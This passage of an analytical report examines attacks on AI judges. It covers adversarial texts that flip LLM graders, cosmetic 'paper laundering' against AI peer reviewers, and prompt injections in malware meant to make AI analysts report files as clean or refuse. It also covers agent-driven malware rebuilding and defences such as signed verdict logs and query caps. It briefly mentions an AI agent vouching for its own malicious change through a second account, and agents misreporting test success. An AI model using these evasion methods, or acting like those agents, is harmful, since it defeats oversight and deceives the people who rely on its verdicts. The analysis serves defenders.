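Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand, because attacks can also fool the AI graders that researchers normally use to count successes. A grader is an AI judge that marks work for correctness or quality. *Auditing the Gatekeepers*, from Palo Alto Networks' research arm Unit 42, reports a 99% success rate in reversing such judges' decisions. Unit 42's tool searches for short, ordinary-looking pieces of text that change a judge's decision from "no" to "yes", and the security company warns that attackers could use them to get prohibited content approved.

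The underlying research supports a narrower claim. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested judges that compare an answer, usually to a mathematics problem, with a reference answer. They did not try to get harmful content past a safety filter. In their harshest test, a short text replaced the whole answer, so the judge had no solution to mark. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, more than 90% of the questions had at least one short text that the judge approved.

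The headline figure counts every question on which at least one text worked, and the researchers had many texts to try on each question, with 936 in one pool. A typical text on its own worked on about 30% of questions, so the headline figure applies to an attacker who can keep trying.

The rates were much lower when Li and colleagues added the text to a wrong answer instead of replacing the answer with it. Omni-Judge, a specialised grader, then approved 58.1% of the answers, a small Llama model 27.5%, and the Qwen and Gemma models at most 23%. Two other specialised graders approved none. The search also relied on the probabilities that each judge assigned to "yes" and "no", which many hosted judges don't provide.

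Unit 42 says that retraining a judge on the discovered texts can cut their success rate to near zero. Li and colleagues found this only for texts similar to those in the retraining data, where Omni-Judge's error rate fell from 99.1% to zero. On texts discovered with unrelated models, simple retraining left the error rate at about 32%, no better than before. Retraining on a more varied selection cut it to 10%, but a new search then found texts that succeeded 12.3% of the time.

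Graders also supply the rewards when developers train other models, and a model in training makes a huge number of attempts. Li and colleagues trained a model on two sets of mathematics problems, with ten runs on each set and a grader deciding which answers to reward. With the original grader, the model began winning approval for wrong answers in five runs on one set and three on the other. This did not happen in any run with a retrained grader.

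### Paper laundering

The quality of a scientific paper, unlike a mathematics answer, can't be checked against an answer key. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers score 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. They then gave a language model each paper and its AI review, and the model rewrote the text once without adding experiments. The researchers call this "paper laundering", meaning cosmetic rewriting that raises a paper's AI review score without improving the science. It differs from verdict-laundering, which concerns how someone uses a verdict after getting it.

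Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewers, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. The reviewers built on OpenAI's GPT models tended to raise their scores more than the one built on Claude, perhaps because GPT models also did the rewriting and language models tend to give higher scores to text in their own style.

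Half a point is a modest gain. The GPT reviewers gave an average score of 7.3 and the Claude reviewer 6.1, so an author who can choose the reviewer could gain more by picking a lenient one than by rewriting the paper. But the rewriting model had only one round of feedback, and the experiment doesn't show whether more rounds would raise the score further.

One objection is that a clearer paper deserves a higher score. Baumann and colleagues reply that the rewrites mostly added cautious or emphatic words. The more substantial changes were largely interpretations that the papers' experiments didn't support. Improvement in the papers therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase, but without an agreed measure of quality nobody can say exactly how much was undeserved. The rewriting model also always had the review, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of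 general polishing.

AI-written reviews are already common. One detection tool classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. In the experiment with 60 papers, the AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. If AI reviewers share preferences that people don't, a rewrite meant to raise one AI reviewer's score may also raise the others' scores.

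### Why the settings are hard to compare

The conditions of these attacks differ in several ways that affect how easy they are.

| Setting | Can a program confirm the harm? | What must survive the changes? | What did the attacker see in the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Yes, by running an exploit | The vulnerability | Verdict, location and explanation |
| Malware detection | Often, by running the file | The malicious behaviour | Not reported |
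| Text filters | No, people must read the text | The message readers take from it | Verdict only, or a score |
| Prompt-injection filters | Yes, by checking what the model did | The effect on the model | Verdict and score |
| Answer grading | Yes, with a reference answer | Nothing, since the answer is already wrong | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" |
| Paper review | No | The reported findings | Full review with a score |

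An automatic check for harm is useful to both attackers and operators. AFCRA's attacker used one to test its revisions before submitting them, and an operator can run a suspect file instead of only reading it. With hateful text, both need human readers, but the attacker may need them only once. Yang and colleagues had people rank the layouts in advance, then used that ranking against every filter.

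Attackers must keep a submission working, which limits them more in some settings than in others. AFCRA had to keep the code exploitable and succeeded in only about a fifth of cases, even with full explanations. A post can look entirely different to a filter and still carry its message, and the attack on text filters needed only three attempts and no feedback beyond the verdict. This suggests that freedom to change a submission can matter more than detailed feedback, but the experiments can't establish this because they used different judges.

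The success rates also have different denominators. Li and colleagues counted only answers that the judge had rejected before the attack, and Becker and colleagues meant to use only texts that the filters had already caught. Yang and colleagues counted every harmful text, including those a filter had missed in their original form. Azure's filter, for example, missed 39% of the insults when they were undisguised and 88% after one disguised attempt. If every insult it still caught was one it had caught originally, the disguise got 81% of the originally caught insults past the filter.

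## What has been observed in real attacks

Public incident reports describe two practices that resemble the experiments. Some malware contains text written for an AI model that might analyse it, and some attackers rebuild their malware repeatedly until security products stop detecting it. No public report so far describes an attacker combining the two. Such an attacker would be revising malware in response to an AI judge's verdicts, as the attackers in several experiments did with code.

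### Text written for AI analysts

Security analysts now often give a language model the readable text or reconstructed code from a suspect file and ask what the file does. In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded to VirusTotal a file containing instructions for such a model to drop its task and report that the file was clean. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the program looked like an unfinished prototype, since it collected data from the computer but only printed it out. Check Point tried the instructions on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither obeyed. Check Point's *AI Evasion* reports that the model in the company's analysis system labelled the file malicious and noted the attempted prompt injection.

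In late 2025 the software-screening company Koi reported that an npm package posing as an extension of a popular code-checking tool had stolen passwords and access keys from developers' computers. One line, which the rest of the program didn't use, stated that the code was legitimate. The package's author apparently included it to get a benign label. Koi doesn't know whether the line fooled any tool, but its own scanner flagged the package because of it.

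In two cases from 2026, attackers wanted to stop the model from finishing its analysis rather than obtain a false verdict. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a Mac program that steals browser data and stored passwords. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, links the program to North Korea with high confidence. The program contains 38 fake system messages about faults and failed operations, formatted to look as if they came from the analysis software. An AI agent that treated them as real might abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

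SentinelLABS reports that aim but doesn't report any test of whether the messages work. A month after someone uploaded the file to VirusTotal, no conventional scanner there detected it. Those scanners look for known patterns in code, while the messages target language models, so the lack of detections isn't evidence that the messages worked. Even so, OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states as fact that the malware makes AI tools misread or abort their analysis. A count of successful attacks based on that database would include this one.

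The security company ESET found the other case, which it calls GuardBreaker, in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloads more malware and contains a comment with a request that AI models are trained to decline. ESET believes the group hoped a model would refuse to read any further. ESET doesn't name any product that the comment fooled.

Attackers have also used such text in software packages. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an analysis of one package, which the security company Socket discovered. According to the analysis, the text could disrupt a poorly built system that passes the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted, but ordinary detection rules still work. ESET adds that another company, StepSecurity, found text in the same campaign asking for a clean report,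 so these attackers sought both a refusal and a benign label. Another npm package contained a huge amount of repetitive text before its malicious code, presumably to fill the model's input limit. That attack would exploit the same weakness as the oversized scripts in Cloudflare's test, which the models could not read in full.

### What the Talos measurements add

Most of these reports describe what an attacker wanted but not how often the technique works. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) does report a success rate. Talos, the Cisco security research group where Fetterman works, collected 84 samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

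That is a high rate for a technique that requires only a few lines of text, and much higher than Check Point's early test suggests. But it applies only to the best techniques and comes from test runs, so it doesn't mean that a third of real attacks with such text succeed. It also covers only the AI analysis. A conventional scanner may still flag a file that misleads the model, or the file may behave suspiciously when it runs.

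An average of 35% could also arise in different ways. If each run had an independent 35% chance of going wrong, an operator could analyse each file three times and act on any "malicious" verdict, since all three runs would fail only about 4% of the time. If the text instead always fooled about a third of the models and never the rest, rerunning a vulnerable model would not help, and the operator would need a different one. Fetterman calls the effect inconsistent, which fits either pattern.

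The history of the oldest family, FRUITSHELL, suggests that many authors don't tailor their text. FRUITSHELL is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment telling AI models that the file only does harmless arithmetic, although the script contains none. Over the following 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four different actors. In the experiments on code review, fixed reassurances like this worked far less often than comments tailored to a judge's objections.

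Text meant to influence a model is also easier to find than most malicious code. Malware developers usually compress or encrypt incriminating parts of their code, but this text must be readable in whatever the model receives, where a simple search can look for it. Harmless programs seldom contain messages to an AI malware analyst, so finding one is a good reason to examine the file more closely.

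Fetterman concludes that such text is always detectable. This is true in principle, but a search for known wording would find the nine copies of FRUITSHELL's comment and could still miss the same claim in new words. Recognising new wording may take another language model, which the attacker can also try to mislead. Some harmless files will also match, including security research, test data, and add-ons for AI agents, which consist partly of instructions to a model, so it makes more sense to treat a match as one piece of evidence than to block every matching file.

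### Why a refusal must not count as clean

GuardBreaker and macOS.Gaslight could get past an AI reviewer by making the model stop, provided that the system around the model then let the file through. The model did not have to call the malware harmless. Whether the system lets the file through depends on the program that turns the model's answer into a verdict. If that program looks for the word "malicious" and passes everything else, it treats a refusal, an error message or an empty answer as a benign verdict. The system then produces a false negative even though the model has made no false claim.

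A safer design has a third result, "no verdict", and holds the file until something else has examined it. ESET recommends running further checks when output is missing and not letting any one language model declare code safe on its own. The further check could be to run the code in an isolated environment, where comments have no effect, or to give it to a second model with the comments removed.

Holding files for review after a refusal creates extra work, because models also refuse when nobody has attacked them. Cisco's researchers compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work. Cisco Talos' newsletter *Sorry, I can't help with that* reports that higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked answers. If a service analysed 100,000 files a day and its model refused on 0.5% of them, sending every refusal to a person would add 500 files a day to the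 review work. An attacker could increase that number by submitting harmless files that trigger refusals.

The newsletter points out that refusals can also help an attacker by slowing or halting an automated investigation, and that waiting for a person may give the attacker time to finish. It argues that security teams, rather than the model's developer, should set the limits on what a model will discuss. That would probably reduce refusals, but it would also give more organisations access to models with fewer safeguards, and criminals already try to steal such access.

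### Rebuilding malware until nothing detects it

Attackers were testing malware against security products long before language models could help. VirusTotal is risky for this because it shares uploaded files with security companies. Criminal services therefore sold similar scans with a promise not to share the files. One of the largest, Scan4You, operated from about 2009 to 2016. According to the US Department of Justice, one customer used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from American shops. A US court sentenced one of its operators to 14 years in prison in 2018. In May 2025, Dutch, Finnish and US authorities took down AVCheck, another large service of this kind.

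These services offer a nearly pure form of verdict shopping. An attacker scans a file, learns which security products detect it, changes it and scans it again. The companies that make the products never see the versions that were detected. Police can close a shared service, but an attacker can also install the same security products on private machines and have AI agents do the repetitive work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that automated this cycle. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and says its evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage operation. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian or connected to military drones. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware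 until it went undetected, then placed it on servers, ready for use. The group's human members mostly adjusted the agents' instructions.

Anthropic concludes that a new detection may no longer slow such an attacker, since the attacker can, "at least in theory", get around it faster than defenders can produce the next one. Anthropic doesn't report how many rebuilds a typical detection required or how long they took. The case study is good evidence that a capable group built such a system and used it in live operations, but it doesn't measure how well the system worked against any particular product.

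The security company ReversingLabs, which says it had classified the malware weeks before Anthropic's report, received five builds of one component in 25 days, which gives a rough idea of the pace. Each build had a different *hash*, a fingerprint computed from a file's exact contents, but there were only two variants of the code. ReversingLabs can't tell whether AI produced them. Changing a single character gives a file a new hash, so anyone who blocks malware by hash has to add a new one for every build. Five new hashes are therefore weak evidence that the group could also evade products that watch what a program does.

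*Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, published by the security company Sophos in June 2026, described an attacker's private testing lab that Sophos linked to ransomware and data theft. The attacker used separate virtual machines to test malware against Sophos's and CrowdStrike's products, plus one with no security product for comparison. The attacker also targeted Microsoft's Windows Defender. Several AI agents, one of them running Claude Opus 4.5, read published security research, prepared tests and reported results. Sophos found that a person still reviewed the work and directed each round of changes.

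The attacker's tool had nearly 80 modules, which tested more than 70 evasion techniques. At first the agents reported mostly failures, but after several rounds of changes they reported that almost every module got past the security products. Sophos found that the lab's test output did not necessarily support that claim. In Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*, Rafe Pilling of Sophos says that hallucination, a model's tendency to state things that aren't true, probably contributed.

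The explanation is plausible, although Sophos has an interest in doubting these results because its own product was one of the targets. It would also make attacks harder to refine, since testing and revision only help if the attacker knows which attempts succeeded. In the AFCRA experiments, a working exploit provided that information. An attacker who relies on an AI agent's summary may keep a version that doesn't work and discard one that does.

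Both attackers also revealed more than they seem to have intended. Anthropic could see GTG-20006's activity because the group used Claude, which runs on a hosted service. Sophos discovered the lab when an unfamiliar machine, registered to one of its customers, set off alerts about files in a test folder. An attacker who uses a downloadable model and disconnects the test machines from the internet would avoid both exposures, though some security products work less well without a connection to their maker's servers.

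### No public case combines the two

No incident report published by early December 2026 appears to describe an attacker who kept revising a harmful submission in response to an AI judge's verdicts until the judge approved it. Each known case fits part of that pattern.

| Case | Did it target an AI system that examines submissions? | Is there evidence of repeated attempts? |
|---|---|---|
| Check Point's prototype | Yes | No |
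| Koi's npm package | Yes | New versions after a detection, but no known AI verdict behind them |
| macOS.Gaslight | Yes | No |
| GuardBreaker | Yes | No |
| GTG-20006 | Not specifically | Yes, automated |
| The lab that Sophos found | Not specifically | Yes, directed by a person |
| GTG-50020 | Yes, to steal credentials | Yes, at about thirty companies |

The npm package that Koi reported comes closest. In February 2024 a project that scans public packages for malware flagged version 1.1.6. The publisher kept releasing new versions, and the one with the message to AI tools, 1.2.1, was not in any vulnerability database when Koi found it. By then the package had almost 17,000 downloads, and npm had not removed any version. But the later versions did not have to persuade anyone. Koi says they had the same malicious behaviour and needed only a new version number, because the databases listed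 only the flagged version. Nothing indicates that the publisher saw an AI tool's verdict or wrote the message in response to one.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report, did succeed with prompt injection. The attacker planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation system, which then handed over the credentials it held. Over about four days, the attacker tried similar methods on roughly thirty AI companies, with small changes for each. This involved an AI system that examines submissions, a successful injection and repeated attempts. The attacker wanted credentials, however, and ultimately access to an unreleased Claude model, which every attempt failed to obtain. A favourable verdict was never the goal. (An AI agent has also revised a pull request after a rejection, but there the submitter was itself the AI under oversight, and a later section covers it.)

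The missing case, in which an attacker tests versions of a file against an AI judge before releasing one, may be rare or may be hard to see. Researchers who find a malicious file have only the released version, which would look like a single attempt even if its author had first tried 50 others on a private copy of the judge. The 38 messages in macOS.Gaslight, which imitate the format of analysis software, might have come from such testing or from quick guesswork. The word-for-word copies of FRUITSHELL's comment are better evidence that no testing took place, because an author who was tuning the text against a judge would have had reason to change it.

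Attackers may also have had little reason to target AI judges. Conventional security products still protect most computers, so attackers gain more by evading those. Few systems have let an AI judge approve anything without a person involved, and GitHub added the option to count Copilot's approvals only in September 2026. As more projects turn on such features, a benign verdict from an AI judge becomes more useful to attackers, and the current lack of cases becomes a poorer guide to future attacks.

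### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts there were. Talos's 84 samples are only the ones it found. Anthropic says it chose its case studies for being notable and novel, so they aren't typical of misuse either. Incidents are also easy to double-count, because several publications often describe the same one. For example, Schneier, ESET and SentinelLABS all mention Socket's findings.

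Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring a rate. Unit 42 searched for 405 malware samples with some connection to AI on computers protected by Palo Alto Networks' products. It found only 12, all of which set off alerts. Most of the others were demonstrations, tests by security teams or ordinary malware with an AI company's name on it. Unit 42 concludes that existing defences catch AI-enabled malware with the same methods that catch other malware.

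The finding is a useful corrective to alarming sample counts, but it doesn't establish that few attacks succeed. Unit 42 could search only for files that somebody had already identified, and it matched them by hash, so it would have missed rebuilt versions of the same malware, such as those GTG-20006's agents produced. Its data from customers' computers ends in June 2025, before most of the cases described here. Even if the 12 samples were independent tests, detecting all of them would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 22%, and the true uncertainty is larger because most were variants of one ransomware family.

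The share of samples also doesn't measure the share of victims, since one of the 12, a fake recipe application, reached more than 50 organisations. Unit 42's conclusion doesn't conflict with Talos's 35%, which measures how often text misleads an AI analyst. Unit 42 was assessing malware that attackers made with AI or advertised as AI, and it largely tested conventional security products.

Labels in such data need checking as well. Sophos's *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed a year of the company's customer incidents. Staff had tagged 86 of them as involving AI, but the review confirmed malicious use of AI in only 34 (40%). Analysts found four more, untagged cases by other means, including the testing lab, which was one of the most informative cases of the year.

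Most of these reports also come from companies that sell defences. Koi's article ends with an offer to demonstrate the scanner that caught the package, and Unit 42's article lists the products that block the malware it describes. Such a company benefits if customers believe that a threat is serious and that its product stops it. It has much less reason to publish an attack that its product missed. Admissions against a company's interest deserve more trust. For example, Koi says it doesn't know whether the message fooled anyone, and Check Point says the first sample was probably nowhere near working.

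Companies that run AI judges hold better evidence than anyone who collects malware samples. They could count how often a submitter tries again after a rejection and gets an approval. Most of these cases would be honest people fixing their work, as at Cloudflare. To find successful attacks, an operator would have to sample those approvals and use another method, such as running the code, to check whether the harm was still there.

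## How a benign verdict is reused as proof of safety

When an AI judge approves a submission, the approval means only that this judge did not object to this version on this attempt. People who see the approval later often see only a check mark or the word "approved", and take it to mean that the submission is safe. The approval they see can omit which version the judge examined, when it did so, which judge it was, how many times a judge had already rejected the submission, and who submitted it. Verdict-laundering relies on these omissions, but they also happen when nobody intends to deceive.

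The invented judge in the first section can illustrate how much it matters when a rejection is left off the record. With its threshold at 70, it approves 9,884 of 10,000 submissions, of which 4 (about 1 in 2,500) are harmful. It rejects 16 harmful submissions and 100 harmless ones. Suppose everyone it rejects sends the same work once more, and the judge decides afresh at the same rates. It then approves about 3 more harmful submissions and 99 more harmless ones, so about 1 in 32 of the second-try approvals is harmful. A real judge would repeat many of its first decisions, so the exact figures mean little. But someone who sees only "approved" can't tell first-try approvals from the riskier second-try ones.

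### What a Copilot approval keeps and loses

GitHub's option to let Copilot's approvals count towards merging preserves one of the five details well, namely which version of the code Copilot reviewed, because the approval lapses when the author pushes new code.

Copilot's name on a review is a weaker guide to how carefully the code was checked, because since October 2026 anyone who requests a review through GitHub's API can choose how much effort Copilot puts into it. In November GitHub added an adaptive setting that gives routine changes a quick pass, which is a sensible way to save money because most changes are routine. But if Copilot decides what is routine from the pull request itself, an attacker may get a lighter review by making a harmful change look routine. The notice that introduced approvals does not mention a minimum effort level for an approval to count.

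Earlier objections also become harder to see. According to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026), Copilot now closes its own comments when it finds that a new commit has addressed them, so the open comments show only what still needs attention. This suits honest authors, but after an attack like AFCRA, a maintainer who arrives at the end finds an approval and no open objections. GitHub also says that a person who closes a Copilot comment can give a reason. The reason preserves some of the history, but the person who wrote it may want the change merged.

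According to Main Branch, a newsletter about GitHub, anyone with write access to a project could dismiss a blocking review until GitHub let projects restrict who can do so. Outside contributors normally lack write access, so the risk came mainly from insiders, stolen accounts and AI agents with permission to change the code.

Many organisations require an approval to show that a second person looked at each change. Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, considers Copilot's approval feature better built than the headline suggests, but advises teams to talk to someone outside the development team before turning it on. This advice makes sense because, if Copilot supplies the only required approval, a company that tells its customers "a second person approves every change" is making a false claim, even though its records still show the right number of approvals. Software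 can at least distinguish Copilot's approvals from human ones, because GitHub's API now identifies Copilot's output.

### Forged authors and genuine signatures

Git, the system that most software projects use to track changes, records whatever author name and email address a person enters when making a change. The security company Manifold used this to attribute malicious code to a trusted developer, and a reviewer built on Claude approved the code. *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity*, from SC Media, reports that Manifold had configured the review to automatically approve requests from "recognized industry legends". The demonstration therefore shows that such a rule is unsafe, but not how often Claude would trust a famous name without one. Shahriar and colleagues did find that forged author details can also sway models that have no such rule.

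Attackers have used false authorship in real projects as well. In June 2026 the security company JFrog analysed IronWorm, malware that compromised 37 npm packages. *IronWorm Commits as 'claude.' It Steals Your Anthropic and OpenAI Keys* reports that the malicious changes named "claude" as their author and carried false dates, some of them 13 years in the past. In a project that often accepts code from Claude, a maintainer skimming the history could easily mistake such a change for routine work reviewed long ago. Nobody reports that an AI judge approved these changes.

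A digital signature prevents this forgery because producing one requires the right secret key. Datadog requires signatures on changes from both people and bots. But a signature only ties the change to a key, and an attacker who has taken over an account or a project's release system may be able to produce a genuine signature.

This has happened with *provenance*, a signed statement of where and how someone built a package. npm displays it on a package's page with a check mark. In August 2026 attackers published ten malicious versions of a tool for web developers, and Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten had valid provenance. Akamai describes another npm attack in which malicious code ran inside a project's normal release process, so the packages passed the same kind of check. The provenance statements were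 true, since the projects' own systems had built the packages, but anyone who took the check mark as a sign of safety was wrong to assume that someone had judged the code safe.

Apple's notarisation is closer to a real verdict, because Apple scans a Mac program for malware before notarising it. In August 2020 the security researcher Patrick Wardle reported that Apple had notarised malware disguised as an update to Adobe's Flash Player. Apple revoked its approval, but within days the same campaign was distributing new versions that Apple had also notarised.

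### A known worm returns to npm

On 7 September 2026 someone published four npm packages containing a *worm*, malware that spreads itself. This one steals developers' publishing credentials and uses them to release infected versions of their packages. Aikido's *A Shai-Hulud npm payload came back 111 days later* traces the file to an attack in May, which used a file with the same hash.

By September npm had begun scanning new packages for malware. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* explains that npm holds each package for 5 to 15 minutes while an automated system checks it. All four packages still became available at 09:25 UTC, and npm replaced them with harmless placeholders at 13:50, almost four and a half hours later, according to registry records collected by the security company Corgea (2026).

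Charlie Eriksen of Aikido said that matching a known hash is "a lookup, not a hard problem". That is fair, but the matching hash belonged to a file inside each package. The packages themselves had different names and contents, so their hashes differed too, and a scanner that looked up only the package hash would have found no match. It is unknown whether npm's scanner made that mistake, because npm did not answer ITPro's questions. It is also unclear whether the scanner judged the packages harmless or released them without a verdict, and whether it uses a language model at all.

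Defenders should expect slightly altered versions to get through too, as Corgea concludes, but this case is weak evidence for that, because the fault that let a known file through may be unrelated to how well the scanner recognises new ones. Nothing suggests that the attacker sought out a benign verdict either. The case matters here because security companies had already identified this exact file as malicious, yet the scanner let it through in a new package.

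It also shows why the date matters. Someone who installed one of the packages at ten that morning installed code that had apparently passed npm's scan. GitHub published warnings at 13:51, but these could not undo earlier installations. GitHub's package firewall, released as a preview in October (GitHub, 2026), checks current malware warnings whenever a computer requests a package and can refuse packages below a minimum age. A one-day minimum would have blocked all four packages, but it would also delay urgent security fixes by a day unless someone made an exception.

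### What companies must disclose when they change auditors

Accounting has a long-standing version of this problem, called *opinion shopping*. A company that expects its auditor to object to its accounts looks for another auditor who won't. Investors then see a clean audit report and may never learn of the objection. (The economic model of ratings shopping, covered earlier, depends on the same kind of silence.)

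US securities rules let a company change auditors but make it harder to do so quietly. Under Item 304 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-K, a listed company must disclose serious disagreements with the departing auditor from roughly the last two years, including resolved ones. It may also have to disclose whether it had already asked the new auditor about a particular transaction or the opinion that auditor might give. The company must also ask the departing auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account, and file the letter publicly.

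The rule about resolved disagreements would be especially useful for AI verdicts, because an attack like AFCRA leaves no disagreement unresolved. Just as the departing auditor provides a letter, the judge's operator should provide the record of a rejection, because the submitter has a strong incentive to play it down.

The audit rules cover what the company asked the auditor it hired, but not what it asked firms it decided against. An AI version would have the same gap, because an attacker who tests revisions on a private copy of a reviewer can keep all the rejections secret. Companies also rarely change auditors, whereas a developer may get several AI reviews in a day. Nobody would read a formal notice about each one, so software would have to keep the record and flag the entries a person should check.

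### A verdict that carries its history

The obvious remedy is to attach the missing details to the verdict. Existing tools already keep some of them.

| Detail in the record | What it lets a later reader check | Existing partial version |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the exact change and of every file in it | Whether the judge examined this version | Copilot's approval lapses after new code |
| Date and time | Whether anyone has found a problem since | ClawHub's daily rescans |
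| Model, settings and instructions | How thorough the review was | Labels on Copilot's output |
| Earlier verdicts and their reasons | How many tries the approval took | Comments on the pull request |
| Verified account of the submitter | Who is responsible for the change | Signed changes |

The judge's operator would have to sign each record and enter it in a permanent log before telling the submitter the verdict, because a submitter who received the verdict first could discard the rejections and keep the approval. Each record would also include the hash of the one before it, so if someone later deleted a rejection, the next record would point to an entry that no longer existed. A project could then accept an approval automatically if the hashes match and no judge has raised a security objection, and send everything else to a person or a stricter test.

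Hashes can identify an exact copy but not a revision. To link a revision to the version that a judge rejected, the operator needs other evidence, such as a shared pull request, a shared account or a measure of how similar the two versions are. Similarity can mislead, since two honest developers may write nearly the same fix.

Privacy is a serious objection to a public log of verdicts. Rejected drafts can contain passwords, unreleased products or personal messages, and publishing a reviewer's objection may point attackers to an unpatched vulnerability. The log could publish only hashes, dates and verdicts, and share the reasons with the project that has to decide whether to accept the submission. Even then, an outsider could guess a short text such as a post and confirm the guess by computing its hash, so a log of content-moderation verdicts would need more protection than one for large software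 packages.

Honest contributors would also have code rejected. In the example at the start of this section, 31 of every 32 second-try approvals were harmless. A project that refused everything with a rejection in its history would mostly refuse good work. It would also teach contributors to test their code privately first, so fewer rejections would be recorded. The history is more useful for choosing what to examine further, and the content of an objection matters more than the number of objections. Ten complaints about variable names are no reason for concern, but one about a security hole justifies running a test that tries to exploit it.

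The hardest problem is that a submitter can open a new account and start with a clean history. A listed company can't easily do that, which is part of why the audit rules work. WorkOS, which sells login and identity software, argues that any process that counts approvals without establishing who gave them is now easy to defeat. It cites an AI agent that used a second account to vouch for its own malicious change (covered in a later section). Requiring proof of identity would make new accounts harder to open, but it would also exclude contributors who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and criminals can buy or steal verified accounts.

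A project can avoid part of the problem by treating an empty history as a lack of evidence, not as a good record. Newcomers would then face more checks than established contributors, as they already do in many open-source projects. Records tied to files are also still somewhat useful when the submitter's identity is worthless. A lookup of the file's hash would have found the warnings from May, no matter who published the worm in September.

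## What limits on queries and feedback achieve

An operator who records rejections can also limit how often a submitter retries and how much each answer reveals. These limits work best against attackers who need thousands of answers from the real judge. The attacks on AI code reviewers usually needed five or fewer, and an attacker can often get those from a private copy of the judge.

### Caps and the price of an account

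A cap on queries per account limits how many times an attacker can try for a benign verdict and how much feedback they get from trying. It doesn't make any verdict more accurate, and an attacker can get more tries and feedback by opening another account.

Suppose a judge approves 2% of an attacker's submissions, each result is independent, and each account allows five submissions. One account gives the attacker about a 10% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.98⁵). The table shows what an attacker with $100 can achieve at different prices per account. All the figures are invented.

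| Price of an account | Accounts | Queries | Chance of at least one approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 200 | 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| $5 | 20 | 100 | 87% |
| $25 | 4 | 20 | 33% |
| $100 | 1 | 5 | 10% |

The attacker is limited by the price per query, which is the price of an account divided by the cap on queries per account. With $5 accounts, cutting the cap from five queries to one leaves the attacker with 20 queries. Keeping the cap at five and raising the account price to $25 has the same effect. Honest contributors would much prefer the higher price, because they pay it once and can use the account for years, whereas a cap of one stops anybody who needs a second review.

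Whether the attack is worthwhile also depends on how much an approval is worth to the attacker. If it is worth $1,000, a 9.6% chance of getting one is worth $96, so the attacker profits on average when an account costs less than that. If an approval is worth $100,000, perhaps because it puts malicious code into a popular package, the break-even price is about $9,600, which is more than any project could charge volunteers for an account.

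Identity checks make new accounts more difficult to open by requiring something harder to duplicate than an email address, such as a payment card or an official document, but an attacker can get around them with a stolen account. An attacker who switches accounts keeps everything learned from earlier rejections, even though the operator's count starts over.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, measured how many accounts an attacker needs to fool an image classifier when a defence bans any account whose queries look too much alike. Six existing attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of images, using an average of 2 to 21 accounts each. At $5 an account, that would cost $10 to $105.

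### Delay and referral to a person

Delaying verdicts slows an attacker who needs each one before choosing the next submission, and the total delay grows with the number of rounds. Blacklight is a detector that clears its memory once a day. Its creators estimated, according to Feng and colleagues, that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack.

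A one-day delay would stretch a five-round attack on an AI code reviewer to five days, which would hardly deter someone planning to compromise a software project. Honest contributors would wait almost three days for each change, at Cloudflare's average of 2.7 reviews per pull request. A delay before publication is more useful because it gives other people time to report a problem, as with the minimum age for packages discussed earlier.

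An operator can also send a submission to a person after several rejections. This ends the automated search and gives the full list of objections to somebody who can ask questions. It only helps if the attack hasn't already succeeded. In the main experiment by Gong and colleagues, 26 of the 33 successful attacks got through by the third review. When the attacker could also edit the description and reply to the reviewer, 62 of the 70 successful attacks did.

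Referring submissions to a person after three rejections would have come too late to stop most of the successful attacks. Even if the person caught every attack referred to them, the success rate would have fallen only from 20.8% to 16.4% for the attacker limited to code changes, and from 44.0% to 39.0% for the attacker with more freedom. Referring submissions after the first rejection would have cut the code-only rate to 6.3%, but a person would have to read every honest submission that needed a correction.

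A better trigger is the kind of objection. A project could let contributors fix style problems and ordinary bugs as often as they like, and refer a change as soon as the judge reports a security hole. The count would have to follow the change to any new pull request, since a contributor can close the old one and start again. (Stopping rules for AI agents that retry after a refusal raise further problems, which the next section covers.)

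### The price of withholding explanations

Coarser feedback reduces what an attacker learns from each try without limiting the number of tries. In experiments by Gong and colleagues, showing the attacker only the verdict cut the success rate from 20.8% to 11.9%.

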